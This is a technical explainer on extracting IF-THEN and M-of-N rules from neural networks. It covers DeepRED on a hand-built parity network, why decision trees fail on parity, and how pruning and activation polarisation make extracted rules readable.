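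The trees could have come out differently. The activation of h₁ is almost zero with no input on, 0.047 with one and 0.982 with both. A tree could therefore describe the XOR neuron using only h₁, as h₁ > 0.02 AND h₁ ≤ 0.5, with the same gain at the first split. The term h₁ > 0.02 means "at least one input is on", which is just as easy to learn from x₁ and x₂, and substitution leads to the same two rules.

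The other blocks work in the same way, except that DeepRED also needs rules for when their XOR neurons are off. The total number of active inputs is odd when one half of the inputs has an odd number active and the other half an even number, so each rule for the output requires one XOR neuron to be on and the other to be off. An XOR neuron is off when its inputs are both on or both off, so this condition, like the condition for being on, expands into two alternatives with two conditions each. The output has two rules of two terms when expressed using hidden layer 4, 8 rules of four terms using hidden layer 2, and 128 rules of eight terms using the inputs.

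### Why C4.5 fails on its own

A tree learner trained only on the eight inputs and the final answer has no basis for choosing its first split. Of the 128 combinations with x₁ = 1, 64 are odd and 64 are even, and the same is true of those with x₁ = 0. The entropy is 1 both before and after the split, so the gain is zero, as it is for the other seven inputs. Making a few splits anyway doesn't help, because the two classes stay balanced after each of the first seven splits on a path, and only the eighth has any gain.

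*Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) considers the parity (XOR) of two unknown attributes among many. A tree with four leaves computes it exactly, but C4.5 picks one attribute at a time, and neither relevant attribute is more informative on its own than the irrelevant ones. Considering more candidates at each split doesn't reliably solve this. *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (2023) analyzes a learner that tries the k best attributes instead of only the best one. The paper constructs a function in which k other attributes correlate slightly with the label, so they always rank above the parity inputs, and the learner does no better than chance on the parity part.

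The difficulty depends on balanced inputs. If two inputs are each on 90% of the time, XOR is true in 10% of the cases with x₁ on and 90% of the cases with x₁ off, so x₁ is an excellent first split. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) deliberately uses an uneven distribution to make parity easier for tree-based models to learn. Zilke's data lack this imbalance because they contain each of the 256 possible inputs once.

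In a random sample of the 256 combinations, the classes are no longer exactly balanced, so C4.5 finds splits with a small gain. These gains are accidents of the sample, and following them can make the tree worse than guessing on unseen combinations. Suppose a path tests seven inputs. Its leaf covers two combinations that differ only in the eighth input, so they belong to different classes. If only one is in the training data, the leaf predicts the known class for both and gets the unseen combination wrong.

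The same thing happens in larger leaves. Every leaf with at least one untested input covers as many odd combinations as even ones. If the training examples in the leaf are mostly odd, the leaf predicts "odd", but its combinations missing from the training data must be mostly even. A tree grown on part of the 256 combinations can therefore be right on at most half of the rest, however C4.5 chooses its splits, and a tree trained on 255 combinations will always get the last one wrong.

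Zilke's data already have this property before any split. Of the 150 training examples, 73 are odd and 77 even, so a single-leaf tree always predicts "even". It scores 48% on the 106 test examples, of which 51 are even. *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017), a follow-up paper from the same group, reports that C4.5's accuracy on unseen parity cases falls as the training set grows, as we would expect from this argument.

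DeepRED avoids this problem because each of its trees has only two relevant inputs. In a random sample of 150 examples, each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ appears about 37 times. Even if an eight-digit input is missing from the training data, the four pairs of digits that make it up each appear there many times, as do the pairs of intermediate results.

### What the experiments found

All 12 of Zilke's runs on this network finished within the time and memory limits, while each of the other four networks had at least one run that did not. With all 150 training examples, or 59% of the possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on every test example. The training and test examples together make up all 256 possible inputs, so rules that are right on both sets are right on every input. This is one of the few cases in which an experiment can give the guarantee that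 Andrews and colleagues wanted for airlines and power stations.

DeepRED still reached more than 90% fidelity with a random half of the training set (75 examples, or 29% of the possible inputs), according to the slides by Zilke and colleagues. Fidelity on this network depended strongly on the number of training examples. The C4.5 baseline never got above 50%.

XOR avoids some of DeepRED's usual difficulties. "Both on" and "both off" are each true for about a quarter of the examples, and every XOR neuron is on for about half of them, so no term is rare enough to make its tree stop at the root. Two splits are also enough to make every leaf pure. If C4.5 picks the right inputs, the trees are exact, so errors can't build up over the six layers of rules.

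The comparison with the baseline also shows less than it appears to. Zilke writes that the baseline would need all 256 input combinations to extract a correct rule set. But a pedagogical method that can query the network, as TREPAN can, could submit the missing 106 and record the outputs. A tree learner could then reproduce the function exactly, provided it keeps splitting when no test has any gain. Gonzalez notes that some versions of C4.5 stop at that point. DeepRED showed that it can generalize from some of the combinations by using the hidden layers. This ability would matter much more with 40 binary inputs, when there would be too many combinations to submit.

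### Could four examples be enough?

Zilke and colleagues argue that DeepRED needs far fewer examples in the best case. For parity over four inputs, they say, a training set of 4 out of 16 possible inputs can be sufficient, because it only has to contain every combination that matters to some neuron. Their example is 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110:

| Example | x₁x₂ | x₃x₄ | XOR of x₁, x₂ | XOR of x₃, x₄ | Parity |
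|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 00 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 11 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 10 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 01 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The claim about coverage is correct. Each pair of inputs takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so does the pair of XOR results on the next level. Four examples are enough even for the eight-input network, for example 00000000, 11011101, 01110110 and 10101011.

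Coverage isn't enough for C4.5, however, because it has no information about which inputs a neuron is connected to. For example, the neuron for "x₁ and x₂ both on" is on for only one of the four examples, 1101. Splitting on any of the four inputs leaves one pure pair of examples and one mixed pair, so all four inputs have the same gain. The rule IF x₃ = 0 AND x₄ = 1 THEN "x₁ and x₂ both on" fits the training data perfectly but is wrong. DeepRED would recover parity from these examples only if C4.5 happened to choose the right inputs at every tie.

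More examples resolve the ties. When the inputs are independent, the two relevant ones each have a gain of about 0.31 at the first split, while an irrelevant one has a gain only by chance. The average chance gain is about 0.01 with 75 examples and 0.05 with 15, the smallest training set in the experiments. With 15 examples, one of six irrelevant inputs sometimes has nearly as high a gain as a relevant one, and the second split has even fewer examples. This probably explains much of the strong effect of training-set size.

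### Why the answer has 1,024 terms

The most accurate rule sets from the XOR network have 1,024 terms, the minimum for an exact rule set in DNF. A rule that leaves out one of the eight inputs applies to pairs of examples that differ only in that input, and one example in each pair is odd and the other even. A correct rule must therefore include all eight inputs, so it covers only one combination. The 128 odd combinations require 128 rules of eight terms each, and the default rule covers the even ones.

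For n inputs, this makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. A layered description that names intermediate results grows much more slowly. Beck and Fürnkranz (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, describe parity over five inputs with 8 short rules, where the flat version needs 16. They first define the parity of two inputs, then use it to define the parity of three, and so on. Each step takes two rules of two terms, which makes 2 × (n − 1) rules in all:

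| Inputs | Flat rules | Terms in the flat rules | Layered rules | Terms in the layered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 128 | 1,024 | 14 | 28 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 524,288 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 10,485,760 | 38 | 76 |

Accepting a few errors doesn't shorten the flat version by much. A rule with fewer than eight terms is right on exactly half of the cases it covers, so among rules that don't overlap, only full-length ones improve on chance. A set of k full-length rules is right on 128 + k of the 256 inputs, so 90% accuracy takes 103 rules. Overlapping rules can do somewhat better, but they are limited too. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) cites a classical result by Johan Håstad that small logic circuits with a fixed number of layers can't even approximate parity well. A rule set in DNF is a two-layer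 circuit, with a layer of ANDs followed by one OR.

DeepRED produces a compact description of the network before it merges its intermediate rules. According to González and colleagues, these rules exactly reproduce the network's repeated XOR structure. If every tree has the same form as in the two-input example, there are 59 intermediate rules with 98 terms in total. This is less than a tenth of the size of the merged result. It is still more than the minimum of 14 rules, because DeepRED also describes the "both on" and "both off" neurons and uses separate rules for "on" and "off".

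Merging the intermediate rules preserves their answers but removes the intermediate concepts that explain them. From the intermediate rules, a reader can work out that one neuron means "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" and that the next level does the same with the results. The merged rules only list the 128 inputs with an odd number of 1s. For example, the rule for 10000000 gives the answer "odd" if x₁ is 1 and the other seven inputs are 0, which just repeats the input. No rule refers to counting or pairs, so a reader would have to compare the rules to discover the pattern. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) uses the five-input version of this contrast to argue that people won't accept learned models in complex domains unless rule learners can also produce layered rules.

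Even the layered rules are only as easy to understand as the neurons they describe, and Zilke had given every neuron in this network a simple function. When González and colleagues trained fully connected networks with the same layout in the usual way, they couldn't reproduce the result.

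## Why does the method fail on densely connected networks?

Even when González and colleagues trained fully connected networks with the hand-built layout on all 256 input combinations, DeepRED couldn't recover parity from a subset of those combinations. Most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer. The rules for that layer overfitted, capturing chance patterns in the examples used for extraction, and each rule set depended on most of the eight inputs. On the remaining combinations, the final rules were right at most half of the time, and they got worse as DeepRED received more examples.

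The paper has no figures for these preliminary runs. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, has figures for a dense parity network of a different shape, with hidden layers of 16, 9 and 2 neurons. This network classified all 256 cases correctly. González extracted rules from it using only a share of the cases and tested them on the rest. She also trained separate networks on the same shares, to find out whether a dense network can work out parity without having all the answers:

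| Share of the 256 cases | Rules from the network that had learned all cases | C4.5 alone | Separate networks trained on this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 47% | 44% |
| 25% | 40% | 39% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 29% | 46% |
| 75% | – | – | 69% |
| 90% | – | – | 92% |

All figures are accuracies on cases outside the share. (The thesis tabulates the rules only up to 50%.)

The rules did about as badly as C4.5 on its own, so DeepRED gained almost nothing from the hidden layers. The network's mistakes can't explain this, because it made none. The separate networks did no better than guessing when trained on half of the cases or fewer, but when trained on 90%, they were right on 92% of the cases left out of training. A dense network can therefore learn something general about parity, although it needs far more examples than DeepRED needed with the hand-built network, where Zilke had supplied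 the structure. González concludes that the extraction methods have a considerable weakness, because they miss features that networks seem to form naturally. The evidence for this is indirect, because a network trained on all 256 cases could have memorized them, and the networks shown to generalize were different ones.

DeepRED also failed with all 256 cases available for extraction. Four of the ten variants that González tried on the unaltered dense network exceeded the 24-hour limit while merging rules, and none of the others reconstructed parity acceptably. After she removed connections from the network, the best rule set reached 90%. On average, the intermediate rules were right in 92.8% of cases for the first hidden layer and in more than 98% for every other layer. The mistakes affected different cases for different neurons, so they accumulated during merging. If an answer depended on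 the rules for ten neurons in the first hidden layer, each right in 92.8% of cases and with independent errors, all ten would be right in only 47% of cases, though not every error would change the answer.

With all 256 cases, C4.5 can always find a useful split in the first hidden layer, so González's comparison with running C4.5 directly on parity, where no split has any gain, only partly holds. A neuron adds up its inputs, so turning on an input with a positive weight can only push the activation up. If an input ever changes whether the neuron is on, the neuron is therefore on more often with one value of that input than with the other, and splitting on it has a gain. However, the trees may have to grow very large before their leaves are pure. González's settings also turned any node with less than 1% of the examples into a leaf, so two cases could share a leaf even when the neuron was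 on for one and off for the other.

### The cost of writing a dense neuron as rules

A neuron with nine yes/no inputs of equal weight that turns on when at least five of them are on takes a single M-of-N rule, 5-of-{x₁, …, x₉}, but 126 rules of five terms each in DNF. The gap widens quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs | On when at least | Rules in DNF | Terms in DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 are on | 3 | 6 |
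| 5 | 3 are on | 10 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 are on | 126 | 630 |
| 15 | 8 are on | 6,435 | 51,480 |
| 25 | 13 are on | 5,200,300 | 67,603,900 |

A neuron needs the most rules when its weights are equal and its threshold is in the middle. With four inputs, the maximum is six rules, and the neuron with weights 4, 3, 2 and −3 needs three. A neuron with two inputs never needs more than two, which is why the hand-built parity network was so easy to describe.

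A decision tree also becomes large for these neurons. For the 5-of-9 neuron, it has to test inputs until five are found to be on or five are found to be off, which takes 252 leaves, 126 for each output. For the 15-input neuron, some paths need 15 tests, so the trees in Zilke's experiments, which had a maximum depth of ten, could only approximate it.

Dense networks can compute parity with this kind of neuron. Suppose the first hidden layer has eight neurons that count the inputs. The first turns on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on up to eight. The number of active inputs is odd if the first neuron is on and the second is off, or if the third is on and the fourth is off, and so on. A single neuron in the next layer can check this by alternately adding and subtracting the eight activations. There is no evidence that the trained networks worked this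 way, but a counting network would fit what González and colleagues describe, with most of the logic in the first hidden layer and every neuron there using most of the inputs.

To extract parity from the counting network, DeepRED would need at least 256 rules with 1,024 terms for the first hidden layer alone. That is more than ten times as many terms as in all the intermediate rules for the hand-built network. Eight M-of-N rules would be enough for the counting layer.

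Large trees also need many examples. An exact tree for "at least four of eight" has 126 leaves, but a quarter of the 256 cases is only 64 examples, which leave much of the tree undetermined. A rough version of "at least four" would do for most purposes, but not for parity, because each additional active input changes the answer, so a tree that confuses three active inputs with four gets those cases wrong. The hand-built network avoided this because each of its trees had only two relevant inputs. When every first-layer tree depends on most of the inputs and is partly guesswork, the merged rules probably behave much like one tree grown directly from the inputs, with the same below-chance accuracy on parity.

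Zilke and González both suggest M-of-N rules as a possible remedy. González would put them in the nodes of the trees, as TREPAN does, but warns that this depends on whether a network's neurons are similar enough to treat as interchangeable without losing accuracy. Zilke notes that such rules may be harder to understand. A 5-of-9 rule is short, but to see why it applied, a reader still has to check nine conditions and count how many hold.

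### Slanted boundaries

With continuous inputs, the cost comes from the staircase that rules need for a slanted boundary such as Zilke's x₁ ≥ x₂. It is possible to work out how many steps the staircase needs. If both inputs vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the best single rule is IF x₁ > 1/3 AND x₂ ≤ 2/3, which is wrong in one case out of six. With k rules, placed as well as possible, the error is

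error = 1 / (4k + 2)

Five rules reduce the error to 4.5%, 25 rules to about 1% and 250 rules to about 0.1%. Halving the error takes roughly twice as many rules. If the neuron has three continuous inputs, halving the error takes roughly four times as many, and each further input doubles that factor.

This matters even when the network's inputs are all yes/no, because hidden neurons output continuous activations, and every neuron above the first hidden layer takes those as input. Slanted boundaries do less damage when all the activations are close to the ends of their range, because the examples then sit in the corners of the space, and an axis-parallel cut can separate corners well. In González's parity network, activations ran from −1 to 1 and were on average 0.78 away from 0. The rules for its deeper layers were more than 98% accurate, so slanted boundaries seem to have done less harm in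 this network than the many inputs to each neuron in the first hidden layer.

### Concepts without a neuron of their own

DeepRED's intermediate rules describe individual neurons, so they are informative only if those neurons represent concepts on their own. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activations across many neurons, and no single neuron represents it.

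Suppose half of all images in a data set contain a loop, and each of the 101 neurons in a layer is on in 60% of the images with a loop and 40% of those without one, independently of the others. A guess based on a single neuron about whether an image contains a loop would be right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all 101 would be right about 98% of the time, and a neuron in the next layer can take this vote by adding up its inputs.

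A tree with a depth of ten can test at most ten of the 101 neurons on any path, which limits its accuracy to 73%. The full vote is a 51-of-101 rule, which would take about 2 × 10²⁹ rules to write in DNF. Describing the neurons one by one wouldn't reveal the loop either, because each is only weakly related to it, so a method would have to look for the combination of neurons.

The example of 101 equal votes is artificial, and real neurons aren't independent. But it shows how a layer can contain a simple concept that a method testing neurons one at a time can barely detect.

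### M-of-N rules for each layer

Some researchers had concluded from such considerations that describing the hidden neurons of large networks by rules was a dead end. Odense and d’Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested this claim by measuring how accurate the rules for each layer can get at a given level of complexity. They used M-of-N rules, which suit neurons better than DNF does. For each neuron, their method works as follows:

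1. Choose a threshold on the neuron's activation, so that it counts as either on or off. The method takes the threshold with the highest information gain about the network's final answer.
2. Choose a threshold for each of the neuron's inputs in the same way, but now by the gain about whether the neuron is on. If the weight of an input is negative, use the opposite condition.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first.
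4. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every M from 1 to N. Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

Sorting makes the search feasible. With 25 inputs there are 325 candidate rules, compared with about 419 million if any selection of conditions could form a rule. The loss combines the rule's error with its complexity:

loss = error + β × complexity

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree. To measure complexity, the method counts the terms the rule would have in DNF, takes the logarithm, and divides it by the logarithm of the highest possible count for that number of inputs. Complexity therefore ranges from 0, for a single condition, to 1. The parameter β sets how heavily complexity is penalized.

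Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, works through an example with a neuron that receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The search found four rules for it at different values of β. The loss is easy to calculate from the published error and complexity:

| Rule | Error | Terms in DNF | Complexity | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
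| 3-of-6 | 6.1% | 60 | 0.227 | **0.084** | 0.129 |
| 2-of-4 | 7.7% | 12 | 0.138 | 0.091 | **0.118** |
| 2-of-3 | 10.0% | 6 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 1-of-1 | 33.0% | 1 | 0 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

The 3-of-6 rule is best at β = 0.1, and the 2-of-4 rule is best at β = 0.3. The most complex of the four rules uses only 6 of the 25 pixels, yet it matches the neuron on about 94% of the examples.

The main experiment used three convolutional networks trained on the MNIST digits. In a convolutional network, each neuron in the early layers takes input from only a small patch of the layer below and shares its weights with neurons that cover other patches. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 neurons, and a softmax layer whose ten outputs are the probabilities of the ten digits. One network used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative sums with zero, and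 another used tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid. In the third, the first three layers formed an autoencoder, which learned to compress and reconstruct images, and only the softmax layer learned to recognise digits.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the rules on 5,000 images. They fed each layer's rules the network's real activations from the layer below, so errors from one layer didn't carry over to the next. Rules that replaced the whole network would do worse.

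In the ReLU and tanh networks, the fully connected layer of 128 neurons was much harder to describe than the convolutional layers. A neuron in the first convolutional layer has nine inputs and one in the second has 144, but each neuron in the fully connected layer receives every output of the layer below. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of these inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but have a considerable effect together, like the 101 neurons in the loop example. The tanh network yielded simpler rules than the ReLU network at similar accuracy, perhaps because tanh flattens out at both ends, leaving fewer inputs that have a small effect.

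The hidden layers of the autoencoder were generally the easiest to describe, but the errors were still substantial. At medium complexity, the rules were wrong on 6.1% of the examples for the autoencoder (complexity 0.144) and 6.6% for the tanh network (complexity 0.18). Simpler rules, with a complexity of about 0.05, were wrong on 9.6% and 8.4%, respectively.

The softmax layer was different. Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted rules from the final layers of two more convolutional networks, one for photographs of 40 people's faces and one for pictures of clothing, and found accurate rules there too:

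| Data | Inputs to each output neuron | Complexity at β = 0 | Agreement at β = 0 | Complexity at β = 0.1 | Agreement at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 256 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 128 | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 1,024 | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

Odense adds three small fully connected networks, whose final layers reached between 96.4% and 99.7% agreement at β = 0.1. The exception was the autoencoder network, for which no rule of any complexity described the softmax layer accurately. (The abstract of the 2020 paper counts autoencoders among the successes, but its results section reports this failure.)

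A softmax layer is as densely connected as the layer before it, since each output neuron receives input from all 128 neurons in that layer. A densely connected layer can still yield short rules if only a few of its inputs strongly affect the output.

An output neuron for one digit has the highest activation for only about one image in ten, so a rule that always predicts "not this digit" would agree with the network on about 90% of the images. For one of 40 faces, the same kind of rule would agree on 97.5%. The extracted rules beat these baselines, but by less than a reader might assume from the high percentages alone.

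The complexity scores can also mislead because they are relative to the number of inputs. By the formula, a score of 0.06 in the digit network corresponds to about 220 terms in DNF, roughly the size of a 3-of-9 rule. In the clothing network, the same score corresponds to more than 10¹⁸ terms, roughly the size of a 30-of-60 rule. A person could read a list of 60 conditions, but it would hardly be a simple explanation, and DeepRED could never write out such a rule in IF-THEN form.

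### Could a simple description still exist?

Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic, but that it can be useful for parts of a network, especially the final layer. They note that they found these limits using M-of-N rules and their own way of ordering the inputs, and they leave open whether better methods could overcome them.

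This caution is justified, because a neuron can have a simple description that isn't an M-of-N rule. For example, the best M-of-N rule for the neuron with weights 4, 3, 2 and −3 and a bias of −5 is 3-of-{a, b, c, NOT d}. This rule is wrong for one of the 16 input combinations (b and c on, a and d off), an error of 6%, which is about the same as for the hidden layers of the digit networks. Yet three short IF-THEN rules describe the neuron perfectly. No M-of-N rule can express that a is required while the other conditions can partly replace each other.

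The search can also miss the best M-of-N rule. Sorting by weight finds it if the inputs can take any combination of values, but not necessarily if they are strongly correlated, as neighboring pixels usually are. The method uses only one threshold per neuron, so it treats an activation just above the threshold the same as a very high one. Odense expects that several thresholds per neuron, which DeepRED already allows, would make the rules more accurate but more complex.

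There is some evidence that a wider choice of rules wouldn't help much. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search with CORELS, a slower method that finds the provably best list of IF-THEN rules within set limits, on small fully connected networks. These are the results at roughly similar complexity, with the complexity in brackets:

| Hidden layer | M-of-N search | CORELS |
|---|---|---|
| Car ratings, first layer (16 neurons) | 90.3% (0.131) | 93.4% (0.124) |
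| Car ratings, second layer (8 neurons) | 98.4% (0.057) | 99.05% (0.053) |
| Protein location in *E. coli* (100 neurons) | 90.2% (0.189) | 91.6% (0.165) |
| DNA promoters (25 neurons) | 89% (0.239) | ran out of memory |

CORELS did better each time it finished, but only by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points. If M-of-N rules were a poor way to describe these neurons, the gap would probably be larger. However, CORELS was set to combine at most one to three inputs in a condition, and it was too slow for the larger networks, where the errors were the main evidence against rule extraction. These results therefore don't show how much a wider search would gain on a dense layer with hundreds of inputs.

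A network with yes/no inputs always has an exact description, even if it is only a table listing the output for every input. Odense argues more generally that, for most practical purposes, a logical system can match a neural network as closely as anyone likes, but may be no easier to interpret. On this view, networks and rules differ mainly in how complex the description is, which depends on what it can refer to. Every rule in these experiments refers to individual neurons. If a layer stores a concept as a vote of 101 neurons, a rule about the result of the vote could be very short, but neither DeepRED nor the M-of-N search can refer to that result unless the network contains a neuron that counts the votes.

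## Can a network be retrained or designed so that its rules are readable?

To make rules easier to extract, González and colleagues retrained dense networks before running DeepRED, so that each neuron had fewer inputs and its activation stayed near one end of its range. Other researchers restrict the neurons from the start, so that simple rules are enough to describe them.

### Removing connections

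Connection pruning sets weights to zero. FERNN removes the smallest weights, but González and colleagues ignore a weight's size and look at how many connections around it have already gone. They call this count neighborhood sparseness:

neighborhood sparseness = connections already removed from the sending neuron + connections already removed from the receiving neuron

Both counts cover only the connections between the two layers that the connection joins. The procedure always tries to remove the connection with the lowest value next. Suppose three inputs feed three neurons A, B and C, and the procedure has removed the connections from x₁ to A and from x₂ to B. The connection from x₁ to B has a value of 2, because x₁ and B have each lost one connection. The connection from x₃ to C has a value of 0, so it is the next candidate. This order spreads the pruning across the network, so that no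 layer stays dense while another loses nearly all its connections.

After removing a connection, the procedure retrains the network in batches of 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). If the accuracy returns to within 1% of its original value, the connection stays out. If the accuracy stops improving before that, the procedure restores the earlier weights and tries the next connection. González and colleagues allow several batches because some removals cause a steep drop in accuracy at first, and the network adapts only later. They try each connection once because they found that connections that couldn't be removed early on could rarely be removed later.

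### Pushing activations to the ends of their range

Rules ignore how far an activation is from a threshold, which matters little if all the activations are near the ends of their range. Activation polarisation retrains the network to produce such activations. The networks use tanh neurons, whose activations run from −1 to 1, so the aim is an absolute value close to 1. For each hidden neuron, González and colleagues compute the average absolute activation over all examples, ρ̂, and add a penalty to the error that training minimizes:

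penalty = β × Σ [ρ log(ρ / ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ̂))]

The sum runs over all hidden neurons. The target ρ is 0.99, and β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the network's errors. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the distributions are for yes/no events with probabilities ρ and ρ̂. The divergence is 0 when ρ̂ equals 0.99, 0.07 when ρ̂ is 0.9, and 0.64 when ρ̂ is 0.5 (with natural logarithms).

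An average activation of 0.99 means that few activations can be intermediate, because none can exceed 1. But a neuron that outputs 1 for every example also meets the target, although it carries no information. Only the requirement that the network stay accurate prevents too many neurons from doing this. The procedure starts with β = 0 and raises it in steps of 0.1 until the divergence is small enough. If accuracy falls first, the procedure stops and restores the last good weights.

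### The twenty-function experiment

González and colleagues tested the retraining on twenty Boolean functions with 6 to 14 yes/no inputs. One was parity over eight inputs. They generated the other nineteen by joining random groups of inputs with alternating ANDs and ORs and negating some of the groups. They then simplified each function and dropped any input that no longer affected the output, because irrelevant inputs would have given pruning an easy advantage.

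Each function had its own network with three hidden layers. The first was twice as wide as the input, the second about half as wide as the first, and the third had two neurons. All the networks learned every input combination perfectly. González and colleagues compared the original networks with pruned versions and with versions that they polarised and then pruned with the penalty still in place. They also added a clean-up step to DeepRED that deletes rules, deletes terms or merges rules whenever this makes the rule set more accurate. In the runs on complete data for González's thesis, this step raised the accuracy of the final rules in 123 of 293 comparisons and lowered it in 7.

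Pruning and polarisation worked against each other. These averages come from the values in the thesis:

| | Original | Pruned | Polarised, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at zero, nineteen random functions | 0% | 93% | 58% |
| Weights at zero, parity | 0% | 63% | 34% |
| Average distance of activations from 0, nineteen random functions | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average distance of activations from 0, parity | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

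The pruned networks lost nearly all their connections, but their activations moved towards the middle of the range. González and colleagues think that each remaining neuron had to encode more of the logic, so one threshold per neuron was no longer enough to describe it. When they allowed only 0 as a threshold, the rules from these networks became clearly less accurate. Networks that were both polarised and pruned showed no significant loss of accuracy under the same restriction.

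With all input combinations available, retraining made little difference to accuracy, because DeepRED already reconstructed almost every function to at least 95%. What changed was the size of the intermediate rules. One of the functions is true in two situations:

(x₁ AND x₃ AND x₅) OR (NOT x₀ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅)

From the original network, DeepRED extracted these descriptions. Both neurons and inputs count from 0, so h(2,6) is neuron 6 in the second hidden layer:

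| Condition | Holds when |
|---|---|
| Function is true | h(3,1) ≤ 0.15 |
| h(3,1) ≤ 0.15 | h(2,6) > 0.32 OR h(2,4) > 0.56 |
| h(2,4) > 0.56 | (h(1,0) ≤ −0.26 AND h(1,7) ≤ −0.65) OR (h(1,0) ≤ −0.26 AND h(1,8) > 0.12) |
| h(2,6) > 0.32 | h(1,6) > 0.32 |
| h(1,8) > 0.12 | (x₄ AND x₅) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₅) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₃ AND x₅) |
| h(1,7) ≤ −0.65 | (NOT x₀ AND x₃ AND x₅) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₅) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄ AND x₅) OR (NOT x₀ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND x₅) |
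| h(1,0) ≤ −0.26 | x₁ AND x₃ |
| h(1,6) > 0.32 | NOT x₀ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅ |

After polarisation and pruning, the same function came out like this:

| Condition | Holds when |
|---|---|
| Function is true | h(3,1) ≤ −0.10 |
| h(3,1) ≤ −0.10 | h(2,6) > 0.88 OR h(2,6) ≤ −0.99 |
| h(2,6) ≤ −0.99 | h(1,0) ≤ −0.01 AND h(1,8) > −0.01 |
| h(2,6) > 0.88 | h(1,5) > −0.01 AND h(1,8) ≤ −0.01 AND h(1,9) > −0.93 |
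| h(1,9) > −0.93 | NOT x₀ AND NOT x₄ |
| h(1,0) ≤ −0.01 | x₁ AND x₃ |
| h(1,8) ≤ −0.01 | NOT x₅ |
| h(1,8) > −0.01 | x₅ |
| h(1,5) > −0.01 | x₂ AND NOT x₃ |

Retraining reduces the number of terms from 43 to 16 and makes the logic much easier to follow. In the retrained network, one neuron represents "x₁ and x₃", another represents "x₅", and a neuron in the next layer combines them. In the original network, no neuron represents x₅. Substitution produces nine combinations for the first situation, and five remain. All five require x₁, x₃ and x₅ plus one more condition, and together they give the right answer only because one requires x₂ and another requires NOT x₂.

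### Extraction from part of the data

In another set of runs, González and colleagues gave DeepRED only some of the input combinations and tested the rules on the rest. They compared the results with those of C4.5 alone, using two statistical tests. The sign test counts only how many functions each method did better on, splitting ties, while the Wilcoxon test also accounts for the size of the differences.

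Without retraining, DeepRED didn't differ significantly from C4.5. With pruning, it did better than C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions when 25% of the combinations were available, a significant difference on both tests. At 10% and 50%, it was significantly better on the Wilcoxon test. The polarised and pruned networks gave similar results. At 25%, DeepRED did better on 14 of 19 functions, or 16 of 19 when it could use only 0 as a threshold. With larger shares of the data, there was little room for improvement.

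The networks had learned all the combinations and were retrained on them, so only DeepRED and C4.5 had limited data. The experiment therefore shows that pruning makes it easier to extract what a network has learned, but not that a network trained on a quarter of the cases would yield better rules than C4.5. The test functions were also small and tidy, and C4.5 can learn most of them reasonably well on its own.

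### Parity after retraining

Retraining did not produce useful rules for parity, the function that had prompted it. When DeepRED had only part of the data, its accuracy on the remaining parity cases stayed at or below 50% with every variant. The pruned networks did slightly better than the others, but their rules were still not useful.

Pruning made the rules for the first hidden layer exact in the two runs on complete data that came closest to parity, with 90% and 80% accuracy, because it left each neuron in that layer with only a few inputs. The errors must have come from the rules for deeper layers and from the small loss of accuracy that pruning permits.

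Even with 63% of its 294 weights removed, the network had far more connections than Zilke's hand-built one. About 109 remained, or nearly four per neuron, compared with two per neuron in Zilke's network. The procedure also doesn't favor Zilke's arrangement in pairs, because it accepts any set of connections that maintains accuracy. A network that has memorized all 256 cases can do that without containing a simple version of parity.

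For parity, González's thesis gives no evidence that fewer connections encourage a network to learn more general features, although she and her colleagues had hoped they would. Networks trained on 90% of the cases were 92% accurate on the unseen cases before pruning, 90% after pruning, and 88% after both polarisation and pruning.

### Networks that can only draw straight cuts

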